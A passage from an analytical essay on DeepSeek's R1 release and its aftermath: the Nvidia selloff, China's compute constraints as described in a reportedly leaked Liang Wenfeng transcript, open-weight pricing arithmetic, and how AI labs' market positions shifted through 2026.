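
The essay attributes DeepSeek's technical success to sustained research, but the sensation it caused to timing. OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, whose $500 billion budget contrasted sharply with DeepSeek's. American technology companies then promoted the idea that DeepSeek threatened the country's dominance, and the fall in Nvidia's share price drew further attention. R1 also came out just before the Spring Festival, a season when several Chinese apps had taken off, and its writing impressed people who didn't need its mathematical ability. The festival helps to explain R1's popularity in China, but not the stock selloff in New York.

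Patel and colleagues offer some support for the rest of this explanation. A month before R1, Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, that was cheaper than R1 and did well on the few benchmarks Google reported. It attracted little attention, so low cost alone didn't cause the reaction to R1. R1 was also Chinese, and anyone could download it.

The contrast with Stargate was misleading, however, because DeepSeek's figure covers one training run, while Stargate was a plan for years of data-centre construction. Participants in Li Guangmi's discussion expected Stargate's spending to take four or five years. They thought the full sum would be hard to raise, because SoftBank would have to pledge its assets as collateral and OpenAI had little cash. One warned that debt would make the plan risky.

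They also saw reasons for Nvidia's shares to fall that had little to do with V3's training cost. Demand for pretraining was growing more slowly, and demand for post-training and for running models had not yet made up the difference. Nvidia was also moving to a new generation of chips, which could cause a temporary gap in sales. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) recall in *DeepSeek Debrief* that investors also worried that DeepSeek's low prices would turn AI models into a commodity.

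The participants expected short-term pressure on share prices, and it came within a day. Their long-term optimism held up well over the following year. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before the selloff, passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and passed $5 trillion that October. Meta, whose higher spending plans the notes mention, had announced $60–65 billion of capital spending for 2025 and spent about $72 billion. In January 2026 it planned to spend $115–135 billion that year.

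Chip shares then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The participants had given no date or price, so it is hard to say whether the fall counts against their forecast.

### Compute as China's constraint

In July 2026 a 42-page transcript of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors spread online. According to Yao (姚, 2026) in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, the file dates the recording to 20 May and carries a warning that software produced the text and may have got some numbers wrong. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (李 and 温, 2026) summarised the meeting in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them the content was genuine. DeepSeek had not confirmed it when Feng (2026) wrote *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed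 in late October.

If the transcript is accurate, Liang agreed with the essay about compute. He told the investors that every visible difference between China and the United States, including talent and the quality of models, could be traced to computing resources. The largest Chinese models used only tens of billions of parameters at a time, he said, while the world's largest used about 800 billion. To train a model of that size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research. It could not afford this even with RMB 50 billion, which is also the reported size of its first funding round.

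According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of those chips, or 8% of what Liang said such a model would take. Liang added that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". In January 2025, a participant in Li Guangmi's discussion had said that DeepSeek took compliance seriously and had bought no such chips. Liang's remark came 16 months later and doesn't disprove that assurance, but it makes it harder to rely on.

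Liang was talking to potential investors and had a reason to stress how much money he needed. But in 2024, when DeepSeek wasn't raising money, he had already said that its real problem was the bans on advanced chips. In a January 2026 note that 网易's *OpenAI 内部报告* reprints, OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team likewise attributes training delays, outages and late releases in China to a shortage of compute. OpenAI is a competitor, and the note also contributed to the American policy debate.

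Liang's account also differs from Li Guojie's reading of DeepSeek as a turn away from brute force. Liang said that DeepSeek based the size of its models on the chips it had, and that the company was still far from any limit to scaling. It worked on efficiency partly because cheaper training would let it train larger models.

He was more cautious about demand. Optimists about chips often appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. Patel and colleagues thought this argument was overhyped but closer to the truth than talk of overcapacity, and they saw early signs of the effect in the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. But Liang said further cuts to DeepSeek's prices would add little use, because potential users could already afford the models. He expected business demand to grow quickly, but thought that with current technology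 it would run out before compute did.

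## What did open weights mean for closed labs?

Nvidia could sell chips to whichever labs did well, but the closed labs now had to compete with a strong model that anyone could download. The Overseas Unicorns essay attributed 70% of the sensation around R1 to its open release and 30% to the improvement in intelligence, a split based on the writer's personal judgement.

### Why R1 caused a sensation and Llama didn't

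The writer traces the opportunity to GPT-3, when OpenAI became closed. Anthropic and Google also kept the technical details of their best models private, which left a niche for a developer willing to publish a leading model and its methods. Meta and the French company Mistral had entered this niche but, in the writer's view, never established a firm position in it. Meta's Llama also had open weights but was received more quietly, and the writer concludes that it wasn't intelligent enough.

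The leading labs had good reasons to stay closed. In an interview on NetEase, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says that a lab spends enormous sums on a breakthrough and that others can obtain the results cheaply once it publishes them. Lee says OpenAI also believes that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will leave every rival far behind, so it naturally keeps its work secret.

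The comparison with Llama makes the 70/30 split hard to take literally. If openness alone accounted for 70 percent of the reaction to R1, Llama should have drawn most of the attention that R1 did. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was capable but closed, drew little attention either. R1 seems to have needed both openness and capability to cause the reaction it did. If so, the credit can't be meaningfully divided between them.

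The writer also lists causes without assigning them points, including R1's low price, web search and visible reasoning. DeepSeek showed users R1's full chain of thought, while OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's, and the writer thinks this made people trust R1 more. DeepSeek's chat app was also free, while o1 required a paid subscription.

### How an open model limits prices

A participant in Li's discussion, as translated by Schneider and colleagues, argued that open source controls the profit margins of the whole market, because customers can use an open model if it does 95% of what a closed one can and the closed one is too expensive. Any cloud company can download an open model and rent it out, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of running it. A closed lab can therefore charge more only for what its model does better.

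Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The table shows launch prices for three reasoning models and the cost of a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 61.5 cents |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 2.2 cents |
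| OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 4.5 cents |

The question costs 27 times as much with o1 as with R1. Suppose o1 answers every question correctly and R1 answers 95 in 100. A customer who can recognise wrong answers, for example by running tests on code, can try R1 first and send only the failures to o1, for an average of 5.3 cents a question. A customer who can't recognise them saves 59 cents a question by using R1 but accepts a 5% risk of error. For that customer, o1 is worth its price only if an error costs more than about $12. Errors may cost that much in legal work or a bank's software, but not in most conversations with a chatbot.

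OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1. If it were as accurate as o1, by the same calculation it would be worth choosing over R1 whenever an error cost more than about 45 cents. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December 2024, so R1 may have affected its price but not the decision to build it. The writer credits DeepSeek with the release and mistakenly believes OpenAI had not been planning new models.

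The price gap later narrowed. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared prices that July for a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens. He found the median leading open-weight model about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whereas R1 had been 96% cheaper than o1 on the same mix. However, GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash was still about 90% cheaper. The participant was right that closed labs would struggle to charge o1's prices for long. But they could still make money, and Tunguz expected Anthropic to report its first profitable quarter.

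Other participants explained why customers might pay more. According to the notes, developers had not moved to DeepSeek in large numbers, because the leading closed models followed instructions better when writing code. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet specifically to use tools, such as search engines and other programs, and DeepSeek had not yet focused on this. Anthropic had also spent a lot of time on safety, and one participant thought DeepSeek would have to do the same to win acceptance in Europe and America.

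DeepSeek's servers were so unstable that many of its users went to Perplexity, an American AI search company. Perplexity had quickly added R1 to its own service, which it could do because DeepSeek had published the weights.

One participant, however, believed that DeepSeek's older V2 model already met most users' needs, and another thought that most everyday tasks might not require a highly intelligent model. For such tasks, an open model could replace a closed one even if it were much less than 95% as capable.

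### Who lost and who gained?

The writer expected consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, to suffer most because DeepSeek had taken the public's attention. Developers would mostly stay with Claude Sonnet, which the makers of the code editor Cursor still considered better. Companies and governments would move slowly, since they buy from suppliers they trust and many interests affect their decisions. OpenAI would be hurt most among the labs, because it had hoped to charge a premium for secret technology. Meta might benefit by adopting DeepSeek's methods.

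The forecast about consumers was wrong for ChatGPT. Bank of China (2025) put ChatGPT's daily users at about 200 million on the web, up 136% in a year, and 184 million on mobile, up 329%. The venture capital firm a16z found that DeepSeek's web traffic had fallen more than 40% from its February 2025 peak, and its mobile use 22% from its peak. ByteDance's Doubao ranked fourth in the firm's worldwide list of mobile AI apps.

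The writer was more perceptive elsewhere in the essay, observing that DeepSeek had not worked out what to do with its sudden audience and that a great business and a great research lab might not fit in one organisation. The writer thought ByteDance or Meta would have taken on the users at once, but also wondered whether the chatbot was only an early form of AI product, which would make the lost traffic matter less.

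OpenAI lost ground mainly to other closed labs. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google began taking consumer market share from it. By spring 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it among business customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic's was about $30 billion in April. These figures show little obvious damage from DeepSeek, although both companies might have charged more without open competition.

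The forecast about developers held up best. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by October 2025, according to the Chinese brokerage 东吴证券 (2026). Businesses seem to have been less hesitant than the writer expected, given how fast Anthropic passed OpenAI. Some of that growth was probably new spending by companies that kept their old suppliers, but it still shows that companies were willing to take on a different closed lab quickly, even if they were slower to trust an open Chinese model.

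Meta did not benefit as the writer had hoped. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab. By the end of July, Willison (2025), a programmer who follows new models closely, thought it undeniable that the best open-weight models came from Chinese labs. Evans (2025), a technology analyst, noted that Llama had pioneered open models but that nine of the top ten were now Chinese. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

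### Is "no moat" consistent with better agents?

A moat, in business, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. The writer presents "no moat" as Google's verdict on OpenAI. But the phrase comes from a memo, leaked in 2023, by a Google employee who thought Google had no moat either. The writer argues that the rush to DeepSeek showed that users have no loyalty to the previous generation of AI, and that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Cursor could lose their users to something smarter. DeepSeek succeeded without any new product design, so the writer concludes that "the model is the application".

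But the writer also claims that a small lead in model quality becomes much larger in agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that model B is 95% as likely as model A to get each step right, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Over n steps, B completes 0.95ⁿ times as many tasks as A:

- 5 steps: 77% as many
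- 20 steps: 36% as many
- 50 steps: 8% as many

Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual difference is usually smaller. Still, the calculation shows a weakness in the 95% pricing argument. A model that does 95% as well on short questions may do far worse on long tasks, so customers with long tasks have a good reason to pay for the better model.

The two claims are compatible if leads are valuable but short. A lab with the best agent can earn a great deal for a few months and lose its customers when a rival overtakes it. This is close to what happened in late 2025. Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the supposedly best model changed five times around November, while admitting that the ranking depended mostly on impressions. But first place only passed between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They kept open-weight labs out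 of it, though none of the three had a secure lead over the other two.

Some advantages have also lasted longer than a lead in intelligence. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's success to its early start, scale and continued innovation, and Gemini's to Google's ability to distribute it. Claude has fewer users but earns much more per user. The consultancy puts these three at over 91% of the market, and DeepSeek, Copilot, Perplexity and Grok together at about 9%. Doubao is not among the seven, so the figures show little about competition in China.

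Consumers may also be more loyal than the writer thought because they notice less improvement. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Yao Shunyu, a researcher who has worked in both countries, says ChatGPT's users feel it has hardly changed in a year. He sees a widening gap between AI's value to consumers and its value to businesses. If he is right, ordinary users have little reason to leave a familiar chatbot, even though companies running long agent tasks have a strong reason to switch.

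Li advised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sell models and agents together, as Microsoft had done with Windows and Office. The advice was good, though Anthropic hardly needed it because it previewed Claude Code that February. All the major labs released their own coding agents in 2025, and Willison calls Claude Code the most prominent. DeepSeek later released its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness. TMTPost reported in September 2026 that it had collected 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in under three weeks. The popular agent OpenClaw had taken about three months to collect that many. Stars are bookmarks and don't show how many people use the software.

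### Who uses open weights, and who still publishes them?

By October 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi had become credible alternatives to closed models in reasoning and coding, although OpenAI kept a narrow lead, according to Air Street Press (2025). Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer still in July 2026, with benchmark results that an article in Times Higher Education describes as almost level with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the model appeals to institutions such as universities because they can run it on their own hardware without paying usage fees or having an outside company record their questions.

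American developers have borrowed from these models too. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, based the architecture of its first model, Inkling, largely on DeepSeek's V3. It also used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models early in post-training, according to TMTPost in July 2026. Inkling still did worse than Kimi and the Chinese model GLM on several benchmarks and cost more to use. By August, Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, were asking whether the main contest was now between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States.

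That division follows national lines only roughly. In mid-2025 Artificial Analysis observed that the top Chinese labs often released the weights of their flagship models, while the top American labs generally didn't. But Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out, and those of Qwen3-Max that September. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2, but kept its best ones closed. The writer had mentioned that OpenAI was considering an open release.

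DeepSeek's incentives have also changed. The writer thought it could give its models away because it had no commercial aims, and compared it to a barefoot man who has no shoes to lose. By November 2026, DeepSeek had raised RMB 105.5 billion in a second funding round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, TMTPost reported. Those investors will presumably want a return. DeepSeek released V4 openly, but it now has more reason to keep a future model closed if it ever takes the lead.

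### Li's later view of AI products

Li returned to competition between products in his eighth quarterly conversation with Zhang, which came out on 24 December 2025. The machine transcript is poor and doesn't label the speakers, but Zhang mainly asks the questions and Li answers them. Li argued that only OpenAI had a chance of overtaking Google, and that the industry was forming an alliance around each company. He thought that whenever one side grew stronger, others would have reason to support its rival.

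He based much of this on ChatGPT's audience, which by his estimate had five to six times as many daily users as Gemini's. He also estimated that subscriptions could bring in $80 billion a year if 400 million people each paid $200. He thought 400 million was reasonable because Microsoft Office had a similar number of paying users. He compared ChatGPT and coding tools to Amazon's early bookshop. Amazon gained customers, warehouses and a delivery network by selling books, then used them to sell other products. An AI company could likewise start with one popular use and add others by training on more data.

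Li accepted that labs took turns having the best model, but he thought an established product and distinctive data could still protect a company, which is a different view from "no moat". He said Meta needed a hit on the scale of ChatGPT, not just another leading model, to justify about $120 billion of planned capital spending. If Li wrote the February essay, he had become much less sure that intelligence matters more than the product.

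ChatGPT's growth and DeepSeek's decline support the later view. Li's account of two camps has proved less accurate, because it treated Anthropic as secondary, and within about four months Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers.
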